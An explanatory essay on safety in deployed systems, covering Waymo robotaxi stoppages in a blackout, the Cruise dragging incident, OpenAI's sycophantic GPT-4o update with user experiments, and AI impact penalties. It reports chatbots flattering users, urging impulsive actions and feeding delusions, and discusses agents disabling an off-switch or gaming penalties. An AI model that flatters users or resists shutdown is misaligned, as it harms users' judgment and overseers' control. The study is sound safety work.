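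The CPUC defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo argued that some of the cars counted might not have needed help, and that some had stopped for other reasons, such as heavy traffic or erratic drivers. Over 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that it knew of 62 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car, which is close to the remaining 4 per cent. It said in its filing that the retrievals include cars parked out of the way of traffic. "Disabled" therefore accurately describes a few dozen cars. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, most of the 7,000 crossings would have taken place without a stoppage.

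The count also doesn't distinguish the worst cases, because a two-minute stop and a forty-minute stop each add one to it. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined at the hearing to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. SFMTA counted 42 incidents that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Its count includes only incidents reported with a specific location, and the agency believes its staff did not record many others because they were busy with the emergency.

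### An illustrative queue

A simple example with invented numbers shows how a fleet can get stuck when every car works as designed. Suppose 800 cars are driving in one area, supported by 20 remote assistants. Each request takes an assistant one minute to answer, so together they can answer 20 per minute. On an ordinary evening, each car sends a request once every 80 minutes. That makes 10 requests per minute, which keeps the assistants busy half the time.

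Now the traffic lights fail, and each moving car asks once every 20 minutes. That makes 40 requests per minute, twice as many as the staff can answer. A car that is waiting does not send further requests, so the rate falls as the queue grows. With Q cars in the queue, the queue changes by

dQ/dt = (800 − Q)/20 − 20

cars per minute. If it starts empty, its length after t minutes is

Q(t) = 400 × (1 − e^(−t/20)).

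| Minutes since the lights failed | Cars waiting | Wait for a car that asks now |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88 | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 157 | 8 minutes |
| 20 | 253 | 13 minutes |
| 30 | 311 | 16 minutes |
| 60 | 380 | 19 minutes |

The queue levels off at 400 cars, half the fleet, when each car spends as long waiting as driving. If confusing street scenes also made each request take a minute and a half, the queue would level off at about 533 cars.

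A test with a single car would not reveal the problem, because one car gets its answer within a minute. A smaller emergency might not reveal it either, because if requests rose by half, to 15 per minute, the staff would still keep up, apart from short queues when several arrived together. This fits Waymo's statement that its confirmation procedure had worked during smaller outages.

The example also shows that multiplying one car's risk by the number of cars can give a very inaccurate estimate of the fleet's risk. In the same blackout, 400 cars would send 20 requests per minute, the most the staff can handle. Doubling the fleet to 800 raises the number of stranded cars from almost none to 400. This is an open-system effect, a consequence that arises because a system and its environment change each other or because many copies of the system interact. Each car is part of every other car's environment,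 so whether the assumption of prompt help holds depends on how many copies of S are on the road.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, close to the ratio in the example. But those assistants could help cars in any city, and Waymo's filing omits the number of requests on 20 December and the time needed to answer them, so nobody can use the example to estimate the real queue.

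### Smith's and Koopman's criticisms and Waymo's changes

Images from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Smith, a legal scholar, pointed out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require freeing certain cars first, which is difficult if the company handles each car independently. Smith also suspected, while calling this speculation, that companies rank and assign requests for help poorly, which could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. In the worked example, changing the order of the requests would leave just as many cars waiting, but staff could first free a car that was blocking ten others or a fire engine. Waymo has confirmed the backlog but has not explained how it ordered the requests. At the March hearing, it told the city that it had since created a form of triage for operational problems, which lends Smith's suspicion some support.

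Smith added that a car that pauses in a traffic lane to wait for advice, when a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3, where a human has to be ready to take over. If Smith is right, Waymo's cars needed more human support during the blackout than their Level 4 label implies.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in driverless vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once, and said it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have problems. Koopman is right that the company had too little capacity to help the cars, but the software contributed to the shortage because it determines when a car requests help. Waymo says it adopted the confirmation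 checks out of caution early in its deployment and is now adapting them to its current scale. The checks probably made each car safer on its own but added to the workload of the staff that all the cars shared.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), Koopman writes that the question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination. He would therefore draw the system boundary around both. With that boundary, a company has to provide evidence for the number of remote staff and their response times.

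In its filing, Waymo defended the cars, saying that they had recognised the dead signals in the vast majority of situations and that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the CPUC to address in its current rulemaking. The company was more apologetic at the hearing. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, said of the handling of the outage that "we did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

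Since the blackout, Waymo has added a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so that they send fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert so that managers can act sooner. Waymo also says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, though Cooper could not tell the supervisors how many people it had added. In the worked example, halving the requests per car, halving the number of cars on the road or doubling the staff would each have kept the queue from growing.

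The first of these changes, marking a region as dark, is specific to blackouts. It would do little after an earthquake, which could block roads and cut the mobile connections that remote assistance needs. San Francisco has therefore asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test them in exercises with city agencies. Koopman and the engineer Missy Cummings want to require additional permits once a company's fleet passes a certain size, according to Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). Fleet size is likely to matter more in future, since Waymo reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 cars.

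From July 2026, a California law also required companies to let first responders reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. The law addresses the long waits on the hotline, but the fire department's deputy chief of operations told the hearing that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled vehicle, and firefighters then have to move it themselves. The city also wants its "avoid the area" alerts to go straight into Waymo's software, which would reduce the need to call. Cooper would not commit to this at the hearing.

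### School buses on ordinary streets

Waymo's cars have also driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, a situation they were meant to handle. This is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo traced the behaviour to features that stop its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles, in its recall report to the US road safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025). After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on.

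The 3,067 cars that received the faulty release shared a design error, as the two identical computers on Ariane 5 did. Cars in a fleet can therefore fail together because of their shared software as well as their shared staff. Shared software also let Waymo correct the whole fleet in less than two weeks, between 5 and 17 November 2025.

The correction may not have been enough. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the defect, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the update. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations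 since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident involving remote assistance in Austin on the clear, dry morning of 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. A software update that makes cars wait for school buses would not help if a remote assistant tells the car that there is nothing to wait for. The case also casts doubt on driverless-car companies' claim that their vehicles would ignore dangerous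 advice, as Senator Markey's office (2026) noted after surveying the companies.

During the blackout, an assumption about the surroundings failed. On the street in Austin, however, the weather, road and daylight were ordinary, so a safety claim about driving within the operational design domain fully applied, and violations there are evidence against the claim itself.

### Cruise's attempt to pull over

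On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, further injured a pedestrian in San Francisco during a manoeuvre meant to reach safety. A human driver had hit the pedestrian and thrown her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked but ran into her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over out of traffic and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars because it could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed still.

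Leaving the traffic lane is usually the better way to reach a minimal risk condition, and under Smith's proposal a car would be expected to do this unless the vehicle or its surroundings prevent it. In this case, a person was under the car and the software did not recognise this. In the blackout, cars caused harm by staying where they were. No single rule for stopping is safe in every environment, so a safety argument also needs evidence about what surrounds the car when it stops and what it might hit or drag on the way to stopping.

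Rules for reporting accidents can miss both kinds of harm if they depend only on whether the car achieved the minimal risk condition (MRC). *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), a proposal to United Nations vehicle regulators from the engineering association SAE, notes that the regulatory text does not require a report when a car reaches the condition in an unsafe place, or when conflicts occur in the process.

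## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: tests of answers and effects on users

The people who talk to a chatbot are the most important part of its environment, and its answers can change what they believe and do. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version was too sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had tested the model's answers and tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of these tests measured what people believed or did after weeks of such answers.

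### How the training changed

OpenAI starts with a model pretrained on a large body of text and trains it on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reward signals to score the model's own responses to prompts, and trains the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

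The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory of a user's earlier chats also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

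A modest shift in weights can change which answer training rewards more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 points and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If user ratings make up a quarter of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.725 to 0.675. If they make up 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68.

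### What the tests showed and why OpenAI released the update

OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model's answers without live users, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, but OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their ratings, preferences and usage. These results were also favourable.

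Some experienced staff who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its Model Spec discourages it, but no test in the launch process tracked it. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made that research part of the launch process.

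OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against the unease of a few testers. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". The trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because thumbs ratings were both a reward in training and a measure of success in the trial. A model that has learned to win approval should get better ratings whether it has become more helpful or more flattering, whereas the testers were judging it by a different standard.

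The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

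OpenAI's launch tests mostly covered misuse and dangerous answers (H in the general safety claim) over a single conversation or a short trial (T). A flattering answer can look harmless within these limits. Telling a woman once that her business idea is promising has little effect, but if a chatbot tells her so every evening for three months, she may put her savings into the business. A test that scores one answer at a time can't detect this. Users' approval crossed the system boundary and shaped the model, but no information about how they fared afterwards crossed it.

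### When a model changes the data it learns from

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a mathematical framework for this kind of feedback. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary machine learning chooses a model's parameters θ to minimise the expected loss, a measure of error, on data from a fixed distribution D. In performative prediction, deploying the model changes the distribution to D(θ). The expected loss after deployment is the performative risk,

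PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where Z is a data point and ℓ is the loss. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces, so that retraining on those data would return the same model. In symbols, a stable θ_S satisfies

θ_S = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_S).

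Developers often respond to changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues study the case in which each new model θ_(t+1) minimises the loss on data from D(θ_t), and they prove that this process converges to a single stable model if three conditions hold:

- The loss is γ-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount γ in every direction and so has one clear minimum.
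- The loss is β-jointly smooth, which means that its gradient changes at most β times as fast as the parameters or the data.
- The distribution is ε-sensitive, which means that a change of size δ in the parameters moves the data by a distance of at most εδ, and ε is less than γ/β.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one example, the outcome is 0 when the model's prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predictions of 1 and 0 forever.

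Another of their examples, about a biased coin, can represent a chatbot. Suppose a model predicts whether a user will give an answer a thumbs-up. Let x be +1 if the answer agrees with the user and −1 if it challenges them. The model predicts approval with probability ½ + θx, so θ is the advantage it expects agreement to have. The chatbot learns from these predictions, so a larger θ makes it more agreeable, and users who get used to agreement come to like it more. Let the true probability of approval be

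½ + 0.1x + 0.3θx.

Here 0.1 is the users' original taste for agreement and 0.3 is ε, the strength of the feedback. If the loss is the squared error, the best prediction equals the true probability, so retraining follows the rule

θ_(t+1) = 0.1 + 0.3θ_t.

θ starts at zero, rises to 0.1, then 0.13, 0.139 and 0.1417, and approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.143. Both γ and β are 2 in this example, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. The performatively optimal value is 0.1/(1 − 2 × 0.3) = 0.25.

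| Model | θ | Predicted approval of an agreeing answer | Actual approval | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.250 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The stable model's predictions are exactly right, so a test on current data would show no errors. But the model has raised approval of agreeing answers from 60 to 64 per cent. The optimal model overestimates users' taste for agreement and strengthens it further. Its risk is lower because one-sided reactions are easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to the loss, which doesn't include whether users are better off. A developer who cares about that has to measure it and add it to the loss.

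Convergence is not evidence of safety either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when ε is small and the loss is well behaved, but OpenAI's accounts give no estimate of ε for ChatGPT.

The framework fits the April episode only loosely. The loss used to train large language models isn't strongly convex, and OpenAI withdrew the update before the loop could run for long. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same distribution, but people may keep changing for months while they talk to an unchanged chatbot.

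### What experiments show about users

The best-known experiments on how sycophancy affects people concern personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the others did, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with 1,605 people who only imagined being in a conflict.

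These experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. They also measured effects immediately after a single interaction. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot held 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks.

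By the end, people with the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is 0.20 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56 per cent of the time. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with others, and Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect on intellectual humility. They chose situations in which the user was doing something that might be unwise, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

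Sycophancy can also mislead people who reason well. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked people to discover a rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a user might guess that they increase by two. If the chatbot then offers 8-10-12, the example fits both rules but appears to confirm the guess. Suppose the user first gave the two rules equal odds and thinks this example is 100 times as likely under the guess as under the true rule. The user would now be 99 per cent confident in the wrong rule. This reasoning would be valid if the chatbot had picked the example without regard to the guess, but the chatbot picked it to match the guess.

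In their experiment with 557 people, 5.9 per cent of those who used the default GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who saw random even numbers. Praise seems to matter less than the choice of examples, since 11.8 per cent found the rule when the chatbot was told to flatter them but not which numbers to show. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) makes a related argument with a mathematical model of conversation. Its sycophantic chatbot chooses the reply that most increases the user's confidence in what they just said, and that reply can be true.

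A large experiment by economists is somewhat reassuring. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had about 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes. The chatbot was sycophantic: 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and it made answers more accurate in tasks that had a correct one. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82 per cent had expected it to push people further apart.

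When the chatbot was told to be more sycophantic, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77 per cent and most of the moderating effect disappeared. Conlon and Schwardmann's result is therefore compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. Sycophancy made the advice worse in both cases, but an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot can still be better than no advice. The pattern may be similar for political attitudes, which Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, using three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models did not affect political attitudes in these experiments, but explicitly sycophantic ones sometimes did.

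### What users prefer

Whether a trial with users can catch sycophancy depends on whether users dislike it. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and were 13 per cent more inclined to return to the chatbot. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected from random choice. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's study, participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

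Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, offer a clue to the disagreement. They gave about 400 people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. In a benchmark test where users pushed for a wrong answer, the version instructed to put accuracy first stayed accurate 82 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for the default model and 9 per cent for a strongly sycophantic one. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the default. Users may be content with roughly the amount of agreement that current models offer. If so, user ratings would give companies no incentive to keep increasing sycophancy, but a company that reduced it would get lower ratings.

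### Severe harms in press reports and lawsuits

Press reports and lawsuits describe much worse outcomes than the moderate changes in attitudes and choices that the experiments measured. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) responded to a *New York Times* article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling", and CNN reported in August 2025 on a lawsuit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide. A lawsuit presents what one side alleges, and we can't learn from either kind of source how often such things happen or what would have happened without the chatbot. We also can't attribute all such cases to the April update. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, notes that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some people's delusions before the update, though the author thinks the update made things much worse.

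Chat logs are more direct evidence of what the chatbots wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5 per cent of their messages. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The logs show that chatbots encouraged delusions, but without a comparison group they can't show whether the delusions would have developed anyway.

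The experiments are too small to rule out severe harms either. If 1,000 people used a sycophantic chatbot in a trial and none came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as three in a thousand at 95 per cent confidence. Among 500 million users, that would be 1.5 million people. Researchers also try to avoid exposing participants to serious risks, as Cheng and colleagues did, so trials tend to leave out the situations in which severe harm is most likely.

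### Tests that include the user

In May 2025 OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an additional trial phase for some launches, with volunteers giving direct feedback. These changes address the specific failure in April, when OpenAI launched the update despite testers' doubts because the numbers were favourable.

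Developers can choose from several published sycophancy tests, many of which Naveed and Fain used. One presents the same conflict from each person's side and checks whether the model tells both that they are right. Another checks whether a model drops a correct answer when the user asks if it is sure. A third compares the feedback a model gives on the same piece of work when the user says they like it and when they say they don't. These tests would probably have drawn attention to the April model's behaviour, but they score the model's answers rather than measure their effects on users.

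A test of effects takes weeks and has to include the user, as Ibrahim and colleagues' trial did, and its designers have to decide what to measure. In its first account, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, but satisfaction can mislead over long periods too. In the three-week trial, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, while their satisfaction with their social lives was lower than in the neutral group. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial with 2,026 British adults, using models that varied in how much they sought a relationship with the user. The appeal of the relationship-seeking models declined over time while signs of attachment to them grew, so continued use is not a reliable sign of benefit either. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot is good for people has to measure something outside the chat,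 such as the quality of their decisions or how they get on with their friends.

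## Impact measures: which side effects the penalty counts

Anyone who tests how a chatbot affects its users has to choose in advance what to measure, and will miss a harm that nobody thought of. Designers try to solve this problem with an impact measure, a penalty they add to an AI agent's objective so that the agent avoids large side effects, including ones nobody listed. With a perfect impact measure, a safety claim would not need its list of harms H. But the designers still have to decide how to describe the world and what to compare it with, and these decisions exempt some side effects from the penalty.

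### Low impact without a list of harms

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from goals that are harmless for a weak AI but dangerous for a powerful one. An AI told to filter spam could shut down the internet, and an AI told to cure someone's cancer could kill the patient, which also destroys the cancer cells. Designers could add forbidden outcomes to the goal, but the list would have to grow with the AI's power. Armstrong and Levinstein would instead have the AI maximise

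U = u − μR,

where u measures success at the task, R is the penalty for impact and μ is the weight of the penalty. They put an upper limit on u, so that the AI can't make up for an enormous impact by doing its task ever more thoroughly.

To define R, they compare the world in which the AI is switched on (X) with the world in which a fault keeps it off (¬X). These worlds will differ in countless ways whatever the AI does. A breakfast that it cooks for one undecided voter could even swing a close election. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w is the list of values that these variables take in a world w, the penalty is

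R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|.

The AI calculates these probabilities itself and can't foresee the effect of the breakfast, so the breakfast barely changes them. The variables don't have to matter in themselves. The hope is that no AI could take over the world without predictably disturbing some of them.

Designers could choose μ by starting with a value so large that the AI does nothing and then lowering it in small steps, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single step might take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may be no safe value in between, because the mere news that the AI had done something could influence economic policy or the development of later AIs.

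### Relative reachability

A year later, a team at DeepMind defined a penalty precisely enough to test it in small simulated worlds. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, consider an agent that finds the world in a state s_t at time t, takes an action a_t and earns a task reward r(s_t, a_t). With the penalty, its total reward is

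r(s_t, a_t) − β × d(s_(t+1); s′_(t+1)).

Here s′ is the baseline state, which the designers compare with the actual state s. The function d measures the deviation between the two, and β is the weight of the penalty.

The deviation depends on how easily the agent can get from one state to another. The reachability of state y from state x is

reach(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N],

where π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), N is the number of steps that the agent needs to get from x to y under that policy, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of zero. If γ is 1, only the chance of ever getting there matters.

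Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all n possible states:

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/n) × Σ over s of max(reach(s′_t; s) − reach(s_t; s), 0).

Suppose a room contains three vases, each intact or broken, so the room has eight possible states. With γ = 1 and all the vases intact, the agent can reach every state. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the four states in which that vase is intact, and the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. Breaking a second vase raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking the third raises it to 0.875. A simpler measure that depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline gives the maximum penalty of 1 after the first vase, so the agent has no reason to spare the others.

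Relative reachability gives the agent a reason not to break each vase, but the reason weakens as more vases break, because the first adds 0.5 to the penalty and the third adds only 0.125. It also weights all states equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value and learning these weights from human feedback. That would probably improve the penalty, but people would again have to say what matters.

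### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the agent's ability to achieve other goals instead of its ability to reach states. They call their method attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designers choose N auxiliary goals, each a reward function R_i that the agent could pursue but doesn't. Let Q_i(s, a) be the total discounted reward that the agent would collect under R_i if it took action a in state s and then pursued R_i as well as it could. Let ∅ be the no-op, the action of doing nothing for one step. Then

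PENALTY(s, a) = Σ over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

SCALE(s) = Σ over i of Q_i(s, ∅),

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

R(s, a) is the reward for the actual task and λ is the weight of the penalty. Dividing by SCALE makes the result independent of the units in which the auxiliary goals are scored. Suppose the agent could collect 10 points under one auxiliary goal and 6 under another after a no-op, but 7 and 8 after some action. The penalty is 3 + 2 = 5 and the scale is 10 + 6 = 16. With λ at 0.67, the value used in most of the experiments, the agent's reward for the action falls by about 0.21.

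The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designers want. Spilling paint in a factory interferes with any goal that requires a clean floor, and breaking a machine interferes with any goal that requires something the machine could make. Turner and colleagues therefore drew the auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough in their tests.

Unlike relative reachability, AUP also penalises gains in ability. If an agent expects its operators to switch it off, disabling the off-switch greatly increases its ability to achieve almost every goal, because it can achieve nothing once it is off. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling the switch. But as Krakovna and colleagues point out, a penalty on gains can also discourage an agent from making improvements that people want.

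### Two conveyor belts and three baselines

The choice of baseline can cause bad behaviour that an agent would not show without the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues give two examples with conveyor belts. In the first, a belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent has an unrelated task elsewhere in the restaurant. If the baseline is the starting state, it includes the uneaten sushi. The customer will make that state unreachable by eating the sushi, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

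The inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, solves this problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it creates another problem on the second belt, which carries a vase that will fall off the end and break. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, the agent is then penalized for every step in which the vase remains intact. Suppose the penalty is one point per step and 15 steps remain. The agent can avoid up to 15 points of penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting.

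The stepwise inaction baseline compares the actual state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized only once for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent may take it from the customer | Agent leaves it safe |
| Inaction since the start | Agent leaves it alone | Agent may put it back to break |
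| Inaction for one step | Agent leaves it alone | Agent leaves it safe |

Krakovna and colleagues confirmed this pattern in gridworlds, simulated worlds made of a few squares. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes with each of 20 random seeds and scored its behaviour from 0 (undesired) to 1 (best possible). With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 on the sushi task. With the inaction baseline, discounted relative reachability scored 0 on the vase task. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 and 0.98 on these tasks, respectively. In a third world, taking the shortest path to the goal meant pushing a box into a corner from which it could not be retrieved. The agent with no penalty scored 0, while agents with either penalty took the longer, safe path.

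Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, using 30 random auxiliary goals and 6,000 training episodes. The full version used the stepwise baseline, penalized gains as well as losses, and had a perfect model of what would happen next. It behaved as intended in all five worlds, avoiding cornering a crate, bumping into a person, disabling the off-switch, offsetting and interference. Each time they replaced one of these features with an alternative, the agent failed in at least one world.

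These are early results, and the conditions favoured the penalties. Each world contained only a handful of objects, and the researchers designed most of the worlds to display one particular fault. Krakovna and colleagues also chose β separately for each penalty in each world, picking the value that gave the best average score on a measure that included the side effect. A designer who doesn't know which side effects to expect can't tune the penalty that way.

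### Delayed effects and the future-tasks approach

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it is about to hit the ground, doing nothing would not save it, so the baseline includes the broken vase.

The off-switch shows how large the error can be. Suppose the operators will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the agent is on. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. The penalty for disabling the switch at the first step should therefore be 250, but it is only 1, because an agent that does nothing at the first step could still disable the switch at the second.

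The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. The agent simulates taking the action and then doing nothing for a while, and compares the outcome with doing nothing from the start. This covers the falling vase if the simulation runs long enough. But *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case it misses. An agent has to go to the shop and opens the front door to leave. If it doesn't close the door, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, which it cannot avoid doing. Once the door is open, however, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door and lets the vase break.

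Krakovna and colleagues propose a different penalty, based on the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later in the same place. Each possible future task i is to reach some goal state. In a world without chance events, let n_i be the number of steps to that goal from the agent's current state, and n′_i the number from the state that the world would be in if the agent had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. The agent earns the extra reward

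β × D × Σ over i of F(i) × γ^max(n_i, n′_i),

where F(i) is the probability of task i, and D is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that. If the customer would have eaten the sushi by default, n′_i is infinite for any task that needs the sushi, so the agent gains nothing by taking it. If the agent breaks a vase that would have survived by default, n_i becomes infinite and the agent loses the reward for every task that needs the vase. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this reward never gives the agent a reason to interfere in a world without chance events. In their gridworlds, the method avoided both interference and side effects.

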